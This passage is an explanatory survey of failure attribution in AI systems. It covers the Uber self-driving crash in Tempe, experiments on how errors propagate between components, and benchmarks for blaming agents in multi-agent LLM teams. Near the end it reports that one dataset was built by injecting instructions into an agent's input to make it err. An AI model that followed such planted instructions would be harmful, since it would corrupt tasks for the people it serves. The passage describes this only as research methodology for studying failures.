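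The log also doesn't show what caused the first error in the chain. In its factual account, the NTSB attributes the software's failure to classify Herzberg as a pedestrian to the absence of a crosswalk. In its analysis, however, the NTSB states that the software could identify pedestrians but would not assign them a goal of jaywalking. That explains why the software would predict the wrong path, but not why it would mislabel her. The report never explains why the lidar data led to "vehicle" at one moment and "other" at the next. A single crash also can't show how often such errors affect braking, which researchers estimate with statistical models of many runs.

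Uber re-ran the crash data through its September 2018 software. The new version identified a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before impact, predicted that she would cross and began braking more than four seconds before impact, in time to prevent the crash. The re-run supports the claim that Uber's changes worked as a group in this case, but it doesn't show which one was decisive, because the new version retained tracking history, allowed for jaywalkers and included other changes.

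Much of this analysis was possible because Uber recorded far more data than an ordinary car does. Volvo's control modules kept only 8 to 15 seconds of data around the impact, and because Volvo's emergency braking system was off, its module recorded nothing about it. As of 2019, US federal guidance listed data recording among twelve safety elements for automated vehicles, but developers did not have to follow the guidance. Pennsylvania asked applicants for test permits to confirm that they met data-recording criteria, but the permit was voluntary.

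### Who was responsible

The NTSB locates faults, but by regulation it does not assign blame for them. Federal law also bars the use of its reports in civil actions for damages.

The NTSB does have to name a probable cause, however, and it chose Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment, ineffective oversight of its safety drivers and lack of measures against *automation complacency*, in which people stop checking a system because it works so reliably, as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing.

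The website Visual Expert objects that these factors omit the driving system itself, which did not identify Herzberg as a pedestrian or prompt Vasquez to take over in time. The official wording does omit it, although the NTSB criticised the design in its findings. The agency expected a system in development to make errors, and concentrated on whether Uber had protected the public from them. That approach is reasonable for an agency trying to make the next test safer, but someone who read only the probable cause would not learn about the lost tracking history.

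Either an attentive driver or Volvo's braking would probably have prevented the crash, so both changes pass the counterfactual test. Placing Vasquez first therefore reflects a judgement about whose job it was to act, which the log alone could not supply. Uber had made the safety driver the main protection in an emergency, and she was watching television. But Uber had also chosen to rely on a person for a task that, the NTSB noted, research consistently finds people do very badly. About five months before the crash, it had cut the crew from two people to one. Its cameras recorded the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the videos, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's. Between April 2017 and February 2018, the company had caught 18 safety drivers breaking its phone rules.

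Sheila Polk, the attorney for Yavapai County, considered Uber's criminal liability before the NTSB had finished its investigation. She took the case because her counterpart in Maricopa County, where Tempe lies, had previously worked with Uber. In her letter of 4 March 2019, Polk (2019) said her office had agreed to review the matter "for a charging decision only". She found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, and her office gave no further reasons, according to the law firm Jones Day (2019). It is therefore impossible to tell whether she thought the design choices were blameless, blameworthy but not criminal, or too hard to prove criminal beyond reasonable doubt. Fortune (2019) reported that she advised the police to investigate Vasquez further. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family.

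Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023, more than five years after the crash, she pleaded guilty to the lesser offence of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, NHPR reported. The agreement would reduce the conviction to a misdemeanour if she completed probation, according to KTNV. Her plea resolved her criminal liability without a trial, so no jury weighed her inattention against the design of the system she was supposed to be watching.

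## Experiments that measure how errors spread from one component to the next

Researchers need many runs to find out how often an error like the changing labels in Tempe does harm. They feed a system hundreds or thousands of inputs, cause or record errors in some components, and count how many lead to errors later in the chain. This measures *error propagation*, in which an upstream error passes into downstream outputs, where it may grow, fade or be corrected.

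These experiments produce a rate, which engineers can use to decide which component to improve first or where to add a check. An injured person needs to know what happened on one occasion, and a rate can't settle that. In the invented chain of classifier and ranker, 41% of the wrong rankings came from wrong labels, but for any particular wrong ranking, 41% is only a starting guess at the probability that a wrong label caused it. Conversely, even a thoroughly explained accident may not show engineers what to fix first, because its cause may be so rare that they would prevent more harm by working on something else.

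### Disturbed images on a railway

*SETA* (State-based Execution Trace Analysis; Chowdhury and D'Souza, 2026) proposes a way to find which components are most often involved when a system of several neural networks fails. The main test system is for a railway maintenance vehicle. One network, the detector, looks for objects in images taken from the front of a train. If it finds a speed sign, it calls a second network to read the limit. Four more classifiers handle other kinds of object, such as main signals.

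Testers rarely know the right output of every component for every image. SETA avoids the problem by comparing each component's output with its own earlier output, a technique called *metamorphic testing*.

1. Run the system on an ordinary image and record an *execution trace tree*. Each node holds a component that ran, its input and its output, and each branch leads to a component that it called.
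2. Disturb the image, for example by adding artificial fog, then run the system again and record a second tree.
3. Match the nodes of the two trees. A component scores 1 if its new output passes every check against the old one, and 0 if it fails any.
4. Count the run as a system failure if any component scores 0.
5. Repeat with many images and disturbances.

A classifier passes if its label stays the same. The detector passes if it reports no new objects, keeps the old labels and draws nearly the same boxes, with each new box and its original sharing more than 90% of the area they cover together.

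For each component i, let Fᵢ be the fraction of system failures in which it scored 0. The component's attribution coefficient is

Fᵢ ÷ (F₁ + F₂ + … + Fₙ),

so the coefficients of all n components add up to 1. Suppose 1,000 disturbed runs produce 200 system failures, and that the detector deviates in 160 of them and a classifier in 120. Both then deviate in 80. The values of F are 0.8 and 0.6, and the coefficients are 57% for the detector and 43% for the classifier.

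### What the coefficient leaves open

If the classifier failed in those 80 shared cases only because the detector sent it a badly cropped sign, a perfect detector would prevent 160 of the 200 failures, but it would prevent only 80 if the fog had made the sign itself unreadable. The coefficient is 57% either way. Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that their scores show correlation, not cause. Fog in the camera image can affect both components at once, so it is poorly suited to telling the two cases apart. SETA also lets testers disturb an intermediate output, such as the crop alone, which would help, but the reported tests disturb only the images.

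The definition of failure is also a problem because it counts a run as failed if any component deviates, even if the final output is unaffected. The coefficient therefore treats an error that the next component corrected the same as one that ruined the result. A component can also pass by being consistently wrong, as when a classifier reads an 80 sign as 60 in both sunshine and fog.

The detector's published checks require the objects found in the disturbed image to be a subset of those found in the original, so a detector that finds nothing in the fog passes. The published algorithm also adds to a component's failure count if the component ran in only one of the two runs. The speed-sign classifier's failure count could therefore rise because the detector missed a sign and never sent it to the classifier.

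The railway images came from an existing public dataset, and the disturbances came from a library with 15 effects at five levels of severity. Only two of the five classifiers ran. Chowdhury and D'Souza give coefficients for ten effects, four of which appear here with their sums.

| Disturbance | Detector | Speed-sign classifier | Main-signal classifier | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Impulse noise | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.013 | 0.103 |
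| Snow | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Fog | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Brightness | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.05 |

By definition, each row should add up to 1, but the row for fog adds up to 0.85. The numbers can't be values of F, because at least one component deviates in every system failure, so the F values must add up to at least 1. They are probably the plain fraction of tests in which each component deviated. If so, the detector accounts for 53% of the deviations in fog (0.45 ÷ 0.85) and 48% of those under changed brightness. The safest conclusion from the results is that the detector ranks highest for all ten effects.

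Chowdhury and D'Souza did not compare SETA with any other attribution method. The closest they came to a baseline was a check on three image classifiers that vote on small photographs, in which SETA estimated each classifier's accuracy from how often its output stayed consistent.

| Classifier | SETA's estimate | Actual accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 84.94% | 83.09% |
| VGG16 | 81.74% | 79.84% |
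| Custom network | 81.33% | 80.00% |

The estimates are all within two percentage points, though SETA ranked the custom network as the weakest when VGG16 was slightly worse. These classifiers don't feed one another, so the check supports SETA's counting but can't test whether SETA follows errors from one component to the next. A third test used software that reads text in photographs. Averaged over seven images, the text stayed within two character changes of the original for 61% of the disturbances. Those results are broken down by image, not by component, so they don't show which component caused the errors. Chowdhury and D'Souza reasonably call SETA a proof of concept.

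### An error rate that jumps and then fades

SETA's coefficient ignores timing, which matters in a car that processes many images a second. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, build a reliability model for self-driving software around it. They divide a component's errors into *primary* errors, which it makes by itself, and *propagated* errors, which an upstream error triggers. The component has a constant error rate of its own, and each upstream error temporarily adds

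α·exp(−β·t),

where t is the time since that upstream error. The parameter α is the size of the jump immediately after the upstream error, and it is zero if errors do not pass between the two components. The parameter β sets how fast the effect fades. Pan and colleagues expect it to fade because a car relies mostly on its latest data, so new images soon override an old mistake.

With α = 0.5 errors per second and β = 2 per second, an upstream error at first raises the downstream error rate by 0.5 errors per second. This increase halves every 0.35 seconds, falling to 0.5 × e⁻² ≈ 0.07 after one second. Over all later times it adds up to α ÷ β = 0.25 errors, so four upstream errors cause one extra downstream error on average.

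The model can also estimate the probability that a single error was propagated. Suppose the downstream component makes 0.1 errors per second of its own. If it errs one second after an upstream error, the probability is 0.07 ÷ (0.1 + 0.07), or about 40%. If it errs immediately after, the probability is 0.5 ÷ 0.6, or 83%. These estimates rely only on timing because the log doesn't record whether an error was primary or propagated.

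Pan and colleagues used only simulated data. They explain that public datasets cover either single components or whole systems (such as California's reports of when self-driving test cars disengaged), without linking the two. In their simulated car, one detector works on camera images and another on lidar data, and both send results to a component that locates the objects. A program corrupted the data for the two detectors, with probabilities based on published tests in bad weather.

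| Weather | Camera detector | Lidar detector |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | 0 | 0 |
| Snow | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| Rain | 0.55 | 0.50 |
| Fog | 0.60 | 0.60 |

Four scenarios, one for each kind of weather, kept the weather constant for the whole 200-second run. In three more scenarios, snow, rain or fog came and went. Pan and colleagues ran every scenario 30 times, fitted the model to the first 180 seconds and used it to predict the number of errors in the last 20. They compared the model with three standard reliability models that describe a component's error rate without using upstream errors.

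Their model had the lowest average prediction error in all seven scenarios. Its advantage was small in constant weather, presumably because upstream errors arrived at a steady rate and a simple average predicted almost as well. The advantage was much larger in intermittent weather. *Bridging the Data Gap in AI Reliability Research and Establishing DR-AIR* (2025) reports that a 2024 predecessor of the model had a similar advantage over standard models. These comparisons support using upstream errors to predict downstream ones. They are weaker evidence for the exponential curve, because none of the rival models used upstream errors.

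A separate test shows that an investigator who keeps too short a record can underestimate how often errors spread. Pan and colleagues generated artificial errors with known parameters and tried to recover those parameters. The usual estimation method compares each downstream error with every earlier upstream error, so the computation grows with the square of the number of errors. Their faster method cuts the record into windows and ignores links that cross a cut. They generated the errors using α·β·exp(−β·t), where α is the average number of downstream errors that each upstream error causes, and set α to 0.3. On a record of 5,000 time units, the usual method estimated α at about 0.295. The faster method gave 0.28 with 100 windows but only 0.25 with 500. With 500 windows it also estimated the downstream component's own error rate at 0.53 instead of 0.50, because some propagated errors were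 separated from their upstream cause and counted as primary.

In the model, errors come only from the stage immediately before, and their effect fades over time. Fading suits a stream of camera images much better than a database, where a wrong entry can do the same damage a year later. The model could also count errors with a shared cause as propagation, for example if a jolt made two components err within the same second.

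### Replacing one component's output by hand

Neither study measured how much improving one component would improve the final output. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (Nushi, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) had measured this almost a decade earlier for a system that captions photographs, in effect by doing a counterfactual re-run on each of 1,000 images.

The system has three components. A visual detector chooses words from a 1,000-word vocabulary for what it finds in the image. A language model, without access to the image, turns those words into 500 possible captions. A reranker then picks the caption that best fits the image. Nushi and colleagues paid people online to correct one component's output, fed the correction back into the system, ran the remaining components and asked people to rate the new caption. The full procedure cost at most $1,850.

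| Simulated fix | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| None | 57.8% |
| Detector: objects only | 69.1% |
| Detector: activities only | 57.1% |
| Detector: objects and activities | 68.0% |
| Language model | 59.3% |
| Reranker | 73.6% |
| All three components | 86.9% |

The reranker was the best component to improve, though the system's designers had expected it to be the detector. Correcting the detector's whole list still left 320 of the 1,000 images without a satisfactory caption, down from 422. Correcting only the activities left 429, but the increase of seven could be chance. These are net figures, and Nushi and colleagues do not count how many individual captions a fix improved or spoiled.

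Correcting a component's input can make its output worse. In one photograph of a teddy bear wearing glasses, the detector wrongly listed a computer. After people removed the word, the caption got worse, because the language model gave a teddy bear in glasses a low probability and described a person instead. In another case, the system's vocabulary lacked the right word, "guitar". A downstream component may also have adapted to the mistakes of the one before it, making correct input unfamiliar.

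For 19.2% of the images, most of the people asked found no good caption among the reranker's ten best candidates, so better ranking could not have helped. The language model's low score, 59.3%, probably understates what a perfect language model would achieve, because people only deleted its ungrammatical or nonsensical captions and did not write better ones.

### Failures that no single fix explains

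One caption mentioned a blender that wasn't in the photograph, an error that each component could have stopped. The detector gave the word "blender" a low score of 0.57, the language model built an implausible sentence around it, and the reranker chose that sentence despite the low score.

Fixing one component at a time gives misleading answers when components interact. In the Tempe crash, either of two changes would probably have prevented the collision, so testing only one would have made it look like the whole remedy. If instead either of two faults is enough to cause a failure, fixing just one changes nothing, so both seem harmless. Testing combinations of fixes would solve this, but the number of combinations doubles with every component, from 8 for three components to over a million for 20. Nushi and colleagues report results for fixing each of three components alone and all three together,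 but not for fixing pairs. The separate gains add up to 27.5 percentage points, close to the 29.1 points from fixing everything, so the interactions were small on average, although some may have cancelled out.

Improving a component can also do harm by destroying a useful relation between two components. In *Fixes That Fail*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) study upgrades that make the downstream model worse even after it is retrained. For example, if two thermometers' errors are always equal and opposite, up to two degrees, their average is exactly right. If the first is replaced with a better one, whose errors are random and never exceed one degree, the average is no longer exact, and retraining the program that combines the readings can't restore the lost information. Wu and colleagues also found self-defeating upgrades in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians from pairs of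 images.

Sometimes a system fails even though neither component is faulty. *Compound AI System Reliability* (Paul and Nandy, 2026) describes a company whose system searched documents and wrote answers from them. The search converted documents and questions into lists of numbers and compared the lists. A routine job began converting the documents with a newer model, while the questions still went through the old one. Either model would have worked if the company had used it for both, but with the mismatch, the search returned irrelevant documents. The system wrote fluent wrong answers for nine days until a user complained. The account is anonymous, so outsiders can't check it, but the mechanism is plausible. A consistency test like SETA's, run after the change, would compare the mismatched system with itself and might miss the problem.

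### Injected faults and real ones

The experiments cover only the faults that researchers thought to inject. Paul and Nandy cite a survey of 160 papers on failure analysis and fault injection that found discrepancies between simulated and real failures. SETA uses artificial fog and snow to test how components cope with poor images. Such tests would not have exposed the flaw in the Tempe software, which failed because a pedestrian crossed where its designers had not planned for one.

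The timing of simulated errors can also be unrealistic. Pan and colleagues' program corrupts data at random moments. In real fog, a detector may miss the same car for many images in a row, leaving later components without good data to correct the mistake. Values of α and β from such a simulation could therefore understate how long an error's effect lasts on the road. Pan and colleagues say the next step is to test on real operating data.

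### Who could run the experiments

Chowdhury and D'Souza describe SETA as treating each network as a black box because it doesn't require access to the network's internal workings. It still requires recording code at every component and the ability to rerun the whole system under identical conditions. Nushi and colleagues needed to stop the pipeline halfway, change an intermediate output that people could understand, and restart it. Uber could have done all this with its own driving software, but a firm that builds on another company's model usually can't.

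Such a firm can change the questions it sends and compare the answers, but it has to treat the provider's whole service as one component, however many models are inside. If the provider updates the service between the two runs, the firm may mistake the effects of the update for effects of the changed questions.

Pan and colleagues' model needs the least information, because it uses only the times when errors occurred. Companies could in principle exchange those times without revealing any other data or any code. But each company would first have to recognise its own errors, which is easy in a simulator that holds the true position of every object and much harder in real use. Their clocks would also have to agree closely, because if the effect of an error halves every 0.35 seconds, a clock that is one second out could hide most of it.

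## Experiments in finding which AI agent caused a failure

A simulator that holds the true position of every object can mark each error as it happens. Nobody has such a reference for a team of agents built on large language models, because the agents do most of their work by writing to one another. A typical team has an orchestrator, which divides the task and chooses which agent acts next, and specialists that search the web, read files or run code. One agent acts at a time, and each turn is called a *step*.

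The log of a failed run lists its steps, mostly in free text, and ends in a wrong answer. An agent can state a guess in the same tone as a fact it looked up, and an investigator may have to visit the web page to find out which it was. Comparing a failed run with a successful one line by line doesn't work, because the same team may go about the same task differently each time. Some runs are also long, at 130 steps. The logs give only the order of the steps, whereas a message in Welder's Arc lists its parents, so the investigator has to work out which earlier steps an agent relied on.

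### Asking a language model to read the log

In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025) proposed having a language model read the log of a failed run to find which agent caused the failure. To test the idea, they built Who&When, a dataset of 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm called CaptainAgent assembled 126 of the systems, each for a single task. The other is Magentic-One, a hand-designed team of five agents. The tasks are practical questions that require web searches and several stages of reasoning. CaptainAgent's runs average about nine steps, and Magentic-One's average about 52.

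Three experts labelled each failure with the agent responsible, the step where it went wrong and the reason. This took them about 84 hours in total. Zhang and colleagues then tried three ways of having GPT-4o look for the same agent and step.

- *All at once*: the model reads the whole log and names an agent and a step.
- *Step by step*: the model reads one more step at a time and stops at the first one it considers a mistake.
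- *Binary search*: the model reads the log, chooses the half that contains the mistake, and repeats this on that half until one step is left.

The table shows the percentage of correct answers when the model also had the correct answer to the original task.

| Method | Agent, short runs | Agent, long runs | Step, short runs | Step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 29.1 | 12.0 | 19.1 | 4.2 |
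| All at once | 54.3 | 55.2 | 12.5 | 5.3 |
| Step by step | 35.2 | 34.5 | 25.5 | 7.0 |
| Binary search | 44.1 | 51.7 | 24.0 | 6.9 |

The best agent accuracy was 53.5%, with the all-at-once method, and the best step accuracy was 14.2%, with the step-by-step method. Both figures are averaged over runs with and without the correct answer. Later researchers have taken them as their starting point.

On short runs, the method of reading the whole log at once identified the step where the error began less often than guessing would. These logs have at most ten steps, so they may be too short for the explanation Zhang and colleagues suggest, which is that language models have trouble finding a detail in a long text. A model would also score below chance if it regularly picked the step where the error became visible instead of the one where it began. Length clearly matters in longer runs, since all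 three methods had a step accuracy near zero beyond about 90 steps.

Agent accuracy is the easier measure because, as *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, one agent may act many times, so a model can pick the wrong step and still name the right agent. A developer who learns only that the web-browsing agent was at fault in a 52-step run still has many steps to read to find the error. The agent labels are more useful when combined across many runs. Across all of Magentic-One's failures, each method agreed with the experts on which agent was the most frequent cause of failure, which may be enough to decide what to improve first.

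### What the agents could see

The Who&When logs contain what each agent wrote, but not everything it read. Suppose one agent finds a date and a later agent doesn't use it. The later agent may have overlooked the date, or the system may have cut it from that agent's input to save space, in which case the fault is in how the system passes messages. A log of outputs looks the same in both cases. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the Who&When failures in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* and judged that developers could not reliably attribute at least 21% of them from outputs alone.

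Chen and colleagues' own dataset, TraceElephant, has 220 failures from 380 runs of three systems: 85 from Captain-Agent (the same team-building algorithm), 91 from Magentic-One and 44 from SWE-Agent. SWE-Agent is a single agent that repairs software, and its planning and tool-using modules count as separate components. They recorded the runs by putting a relay program between each system and its language model. The relay copied every request and reply without any change to the agents.

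| Part of the record | Contents |
|---|---|
| Whole run | The task, the agents' instructions and tools, the system's design and code |
| Input to each step | The step number, the agent and the complete text it received |
| Output of each step | The agent's reply and, if it used a tool, the tool's name, arguments, results and status |

Each failure also comes with a runnable copy of the system. Chen and colleagues tested Zhang and colleagues' three methods and added two, in which the attributing model is itself an agent. In the *static* version, it can list all outputs, open the input and output of any step, and submit an answer. The *dynamic* version adds counterfactual re-runs:

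1. The static version proposes up to three suspects, each with a reason and a description of what the step should have produced.
2. The program replays the run as far as a suspected step.
3. It changes the step's input to steer the agent away from the error.
4. It watches the next three steps to see whether they go as expected or the old failure returns.

In the main experiments, GPT-4o attributed each failure to an agent. It had the correct answer to the task or, for software repairs, the test results.

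| What the attributing agent could use | Agent accuracy | Step accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | 54% | 17% |
| Outputs and information about the whole run | 56% | 19% |
| Outputs and inputs | 57% | 23% |
| Full trace | 66% | 30% |
| Full trace and re-runs | 67% | 33% |

Adding the inputs alone raised step accuracy by six points, and adding the information about the whole run alone raised it by two, but adding both raised it by 13. A likely reason is that an agent's input is hard to judge without knowing the agent's job. This is probably the study's most useful result for a developer choosing what to log.

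Re-running helped much less, raising step accuracy by three points, or about six more correct steps among the 220 failures. Without the correct answer, the gain was only half as large, from 26.1% for the static version to 27.6% for the dynamic one. Chen and colleagues suggest that re-runs can partly make up for a missing answer, but these figures offer little support for that.

Early mistakes were the hardest to find. In Magentic-One's runs, step accuracy was 8% for failures that began early and 52% for those that began late. If an orchestrator divides a task badly at the start, the problem may not be visible until several agents have completed their parts.

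### Two definitions of the decisive error

To judge whether an answer is correct, researchers need a rule for which step to blame when a run contains several mistakes. Who&When and TraceElephant use different rules.

In Who&When, Z(τ) = 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds. Let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the same run after someone replaces agent i's mistake at step t with a correct action. The mistake is decisive if

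Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0,

and if several mistakes qualify, the label goes to the earliest. In other words, the culprit is the earliest mistake whose correction would reverse the failure.

TraceElephant's label goes to the earliest step after which failure is inevitable:

t* = the smallest t such that every feasible continuation after step t fails.

Chen and colleagues illustrate the difference with an example in which an agent invents a fact and a verifier fails to catch it two steps later. In the version below, the fact is a date.

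| Step | Component | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Researcher | Invents a date |
| 5 | Writer | Uses the date in a draft |
| 6 | Verifier | Should check the facts, but approves the draft |
| 7 | Writer | Submits the wrong answer |

Correcting step 4 would reverse the failure, because the draft would contain the right date. Correcting step 6 would also reverse it, because the verifier would send the draft back. Under the Who&When rule, both mistakes are decisive, and the researcher is blamed because its mistake came first. Under the TraceElephant rule, the run can still succeed after steps 4 and 5 because the verifier hasn't checked the draft yet. Failure becomes inevitable at step 6, so the verifier is blamed.

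If the team had no verifier and the writer never checked dates, failure would be inevitable after step 4 and both rules would select the researcher. Adding a verifier therefore moves the TraceElephant label from the researcher to another component, even though the researcher's behavior hasn't changed. The NTSB reasoned similarly about the Tempe crash when it put Vasquez's inattention first, since Uber had made her responsible for catching the software's errors.

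Zhang and colleagues allow the actions after a mistake is corrected to be "adjusted accordingly to ensure correctness". If this literally means that every later action becomes correct too, correcting almost any mistake will make the run succeed, and the earliest decisive error is the first mistake. If the other agents instead act as they normally would, the outcome may differ from one re-run to the next.

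The word "feasible" is a problem in the TraceElephant rule because a language model can produce almost any text with some small probability. The writer might happen to correct the date at step 7, so strictly, failure isn't inevitable until the team submits its answer. Chen and colleagues avoid this problem by considering which component was supposed to catch the error. That is sensible, but it makes the label depend on the system's design as well as on what happened in the run.

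People labeled both datasets by reading logs, without making the corrections that the definitions describe. TraceElephant's re-runs don't test its definition either, because they stop after three steps. Chen and colleagues say the re-runs test only whether a step was locally responsible.

### Whether there is one correct answer

Chen and colleagues measured how well their three annotators agreed before discussing the cases, using Krippendorff's alpha:

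α = 1 − Dₒ ÷ Dₑ,

where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0. Alpha was 0.72 for the agent and 0.64 for the step, so disagreement about the step was 36% of what chance would produce. Klaus Krippendorff, who devised the measure, recommended relying on data with an alpha of at least 0.8 and treated 0.667 as the lowest value for even tentative conclusions. By that standard, the first-round agent labels support tentative conclusions and the step labels fall just short. It is also unclear how many failures went into the calculation, because Chen and colleagues write that they divided the runs evenly among the annotators, while alpha needs at least two people to label the same run.

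The annotators then discussed the doubtful cases until they all agreed. Zhang and colleagues' experts did the same after each had marked 15% to 30% of their own labels as uncertain. Three people settled on each answer through discussion, but another three might have settled on a different one. The benchmark counts a model's answer as wrong if it differs from the final label, even though one of the annotators may have chosen that answer at first.

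*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (In, Kim and colleagues, 2026) drops the assumption that each failure has a single cause. For its dataset, MP-Bench, three experts each reviewed 289 failed runs and marked every step they thought had helped cause the failure, giving a reason and a better alternative for each. Of the marked steps, 56.1% were marked by only one expert, 27.8% by two and 16.2% by all three.

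In and colleagues attribute the experts' disagreement to legitimate differences of perspective. For example, one analyst may expect a team to search the web first and count an early attempt to write code as a mistake, while another finds the code acceptable. This surely explains some of the disagreement. But an expert who spends half an hour on a long run can also miss a mistake that they would accept if a colleague pointed it out. The other two groups of annotators resolved their differences by talking. In and colleagues kept the experts' work independent, so their percentages reflect both differences of opinion and oversights.

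MP-Bench ranks the steps in each run by how many experts marked them. To test a model, In and colleagues gave it each log three times, ranked the steps by how often it named them, and scored the match between the two rankings from 0 to 1, with most weight on the top places. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.44 on long runs and 0.79 on short ones, while random rankings scored 0.13 and 0.31. In and colleagues conclude that models did badly on Who&When because of the benchmark's design, not a lack of ability. This may be partly right, but they changed the models, the runs and the scoring all at once, and it is easier to score well when a ranking earns partial credit than when only the exact step counts.

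A developer can still use the ranking to decide which suspected steps to check first. A step that all three experts marked is a good place to start.

### Searching a graph of dependencies

Most models that attribute failures read the log in order, although the step that matters may depend on a much earlier one. *DCFA* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) has a model turn the log into a graph first.

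1. A language model lists the steps that look wrong, with reasons.
2. It links an earlier step to a later one if it judges that the later step would not have happened without the earlier one, and that the earlier one was enough to bring it about.
3. Using the log, the graph and the correct answer to the task, it proposes a suspect.
4. A second, smaller model writes a corrected version of the run and estimates how much each correction would help.
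5. Starting from the suspect, the search follows the links forwards and backwards. It moves each time to the neighbour whose correction helps most, and stops when none helps.
6. The model picks the decisive error from the steps that the search collected.

The estimate in step 4 uses a mixed log. Steps 1 to i are in their corrected form and the later ones stay as they were. The model predicts the outcome of this mixed run, and the program calculates S(i), the similarity in meaning between that outcome and the correct answer. The value of correcting step i is

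ΔS(i) = S(i) − S(i − 1).

With invented numbers, if S(11) = 0.55 and S(12) = 0.90, correcting step 12 is worth 0.35.

Wang and colleagues illustrate the method with a 15-step run in which Magentic-One had to find the character missing from a program in Unlambda, an obscure programming language. The right answer was a backtick, but Magentic-One answered "k". At step 8, the web-browsing agent returned incomplete definitions of the language's operators. The orchestrator passed them on unchecked at step 9, and the assistant agent made up a solution from them at step 12. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the method first flagged step 9 as the likely cause, then switched to step 12, which Wang and colleagues treat as the correct label. They found that correcting step 8 or step 9 would not fully repair the run.

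The way the estimate works may partly explain that finding. In the mixed log for step 8, the definitions are complete, but the assistant's made-up solution at step 12 is unchanged. In a real re-run, the assistant would read the complete definitions and might not need to invent a solution. The method will therefore tend to undervalue early corrections that work by changing what later agents do. Wang and colleagues use the words "causal-inspired" and "counterfactual-inspired" throughout, which is suitably modest because the method never re-runs the system.

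They tested it on Who&When with six language models. ECHO, the strongest earlier method in their comparison, summarises the log at several levels of detail and combines several analyses.

| Method | Short runs, average | Short runs, best model | Long runs, average | Long runs, best model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 27.7% | 34.1% | 13.5% | 15.5% |
| ECHO | 32.3% | 40.5% | 16.7% | 20.7% |
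| DCFA | 44.8% | 53.2% | 20.7% | 24.1% |

The figures are step accuracies. DCFA did best on short runs with DeepSeek-R1 and on long runs with GPT-5. It improved substantially on ECHO for short runs, getting 67 of 126 correct compared with ECHO's best of 51. On long runs, it got 14 of 58 correct, compared with 12. The full method takes about 300 seconds per log, while ECHO takes about 31. Without the search and the estimates (steps 4 to 6), DCFA takes about 32 seconds and loses less than three points of accuracy overall.

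ECHO's code was not public, so Wang and colleagues rebuilt the method from its published description. Chen and colleagues had tried to rebuild ECHO and three other methods but could not match the published results, so all comparisons with rebuilt methods deserve some caution.

### What a high score measures

No single figure is the best current score, because DCFA scored 53.2% and 24.1% on Who&When, while re-runs scored 33% on TraceElephant, with an older model and a different definition of the culprit. In all three cases the method had the correct answer to the task, which a developer testing a system usually has, but someone investigating a failure in everyday use may not. In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, removing the answer cut the step-by-step method's step accuracy on short runs from 25.5% to 15.3%. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*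 (2026) compares several newer methods and also finds step accuracy markedly below agent accuracy for all of them.

How impressive a score is also depends on what guessing would achieve. DCFA's best result on short runs is not quite three times the score expected from random guessing, while its best on long runs is nearly six times. If mistakes tend to occur in the same place, always guessing that place can beat guessing at random. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) therefore recommends testing rules that always choose the first, middle or last step, and subtracting the best rule's accuracy from the method's.

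Some researchers avoid the problem of disagreeing annotators by causing the failures themselves. To build Who&When Pro, a newer dataset, researchers added an instruction to an agent's input at one step to make it err, then let the run continue. They know which step they tampered with, so nobody has to judge which one caused the failure. But *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examined 311 of these runs, from an agent called ALFAgent that plays a text-based game, and found that the tampering can leave traces.

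Xu and Gao trained a simple classifier that scores each step using only the words in that step. It found the tampered step in all 311 runs. A simpler rule, choosing the last step that contains any reasoning, was right in 310, because the agent's reasoning was missing from every step after the error. Neither method can detect a mistake that shows only when two steps are compared, such as an agent declaring a book ready to be put away when an earlier step recorded that the book wasn't there.

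GPT-4.1 identified the step that caused the failure in 58.8% of the runs, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so in 57.2%. Small models trained on the dataset's labels scored at least 99.7%. Xu and Gao then filled in the missing reasoning after the error without changing the error itself. The trained models' scores fell by between 31 and 99 points, while GPT-4.1's fell by about four and Claude Sonnet 5's by nine. The trained models had mostly learned to find where the reasoning stopped, so they would be of little use on a real failure.

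A second dataset in the audit, AFTraj, mixes 108 injected failures with 55 that agents produced by themselves.

| Method | Injected failures | Natural failures | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier that reads one step at a time | 65.7% | 20.0% | 50.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 48.1% | 54.5% | 50.3% |

The two methods tie overall only because of AFTraj's particular mix of injected and natural failures. Injection may not explain the whole difference, because all the coding failures were injected and most of the natural ones came from another kind of task. Still, the result supports the doubt about artificial faults that applied to the fog and snow in the railway experiments.

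Allowing several culprits also lets a method earn credit by blaming every agent. In a third dataset, Aegis, the task is to name every faulty agent, and incomplete or overlong lists earn partial credit. Xu and Gao found that blaming every agent in every run scored 49.2%, almost the same as GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When only an exactly correct list counted, blaming every agent scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

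### Running the agents again

All the definitions of a decisive error depend on what would have happened if the error had been corrected, and reading a log can only suggest this. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026) argue in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* that a claim about cause should rest on a re-run from a saved point, or on a method checked against re-runs.

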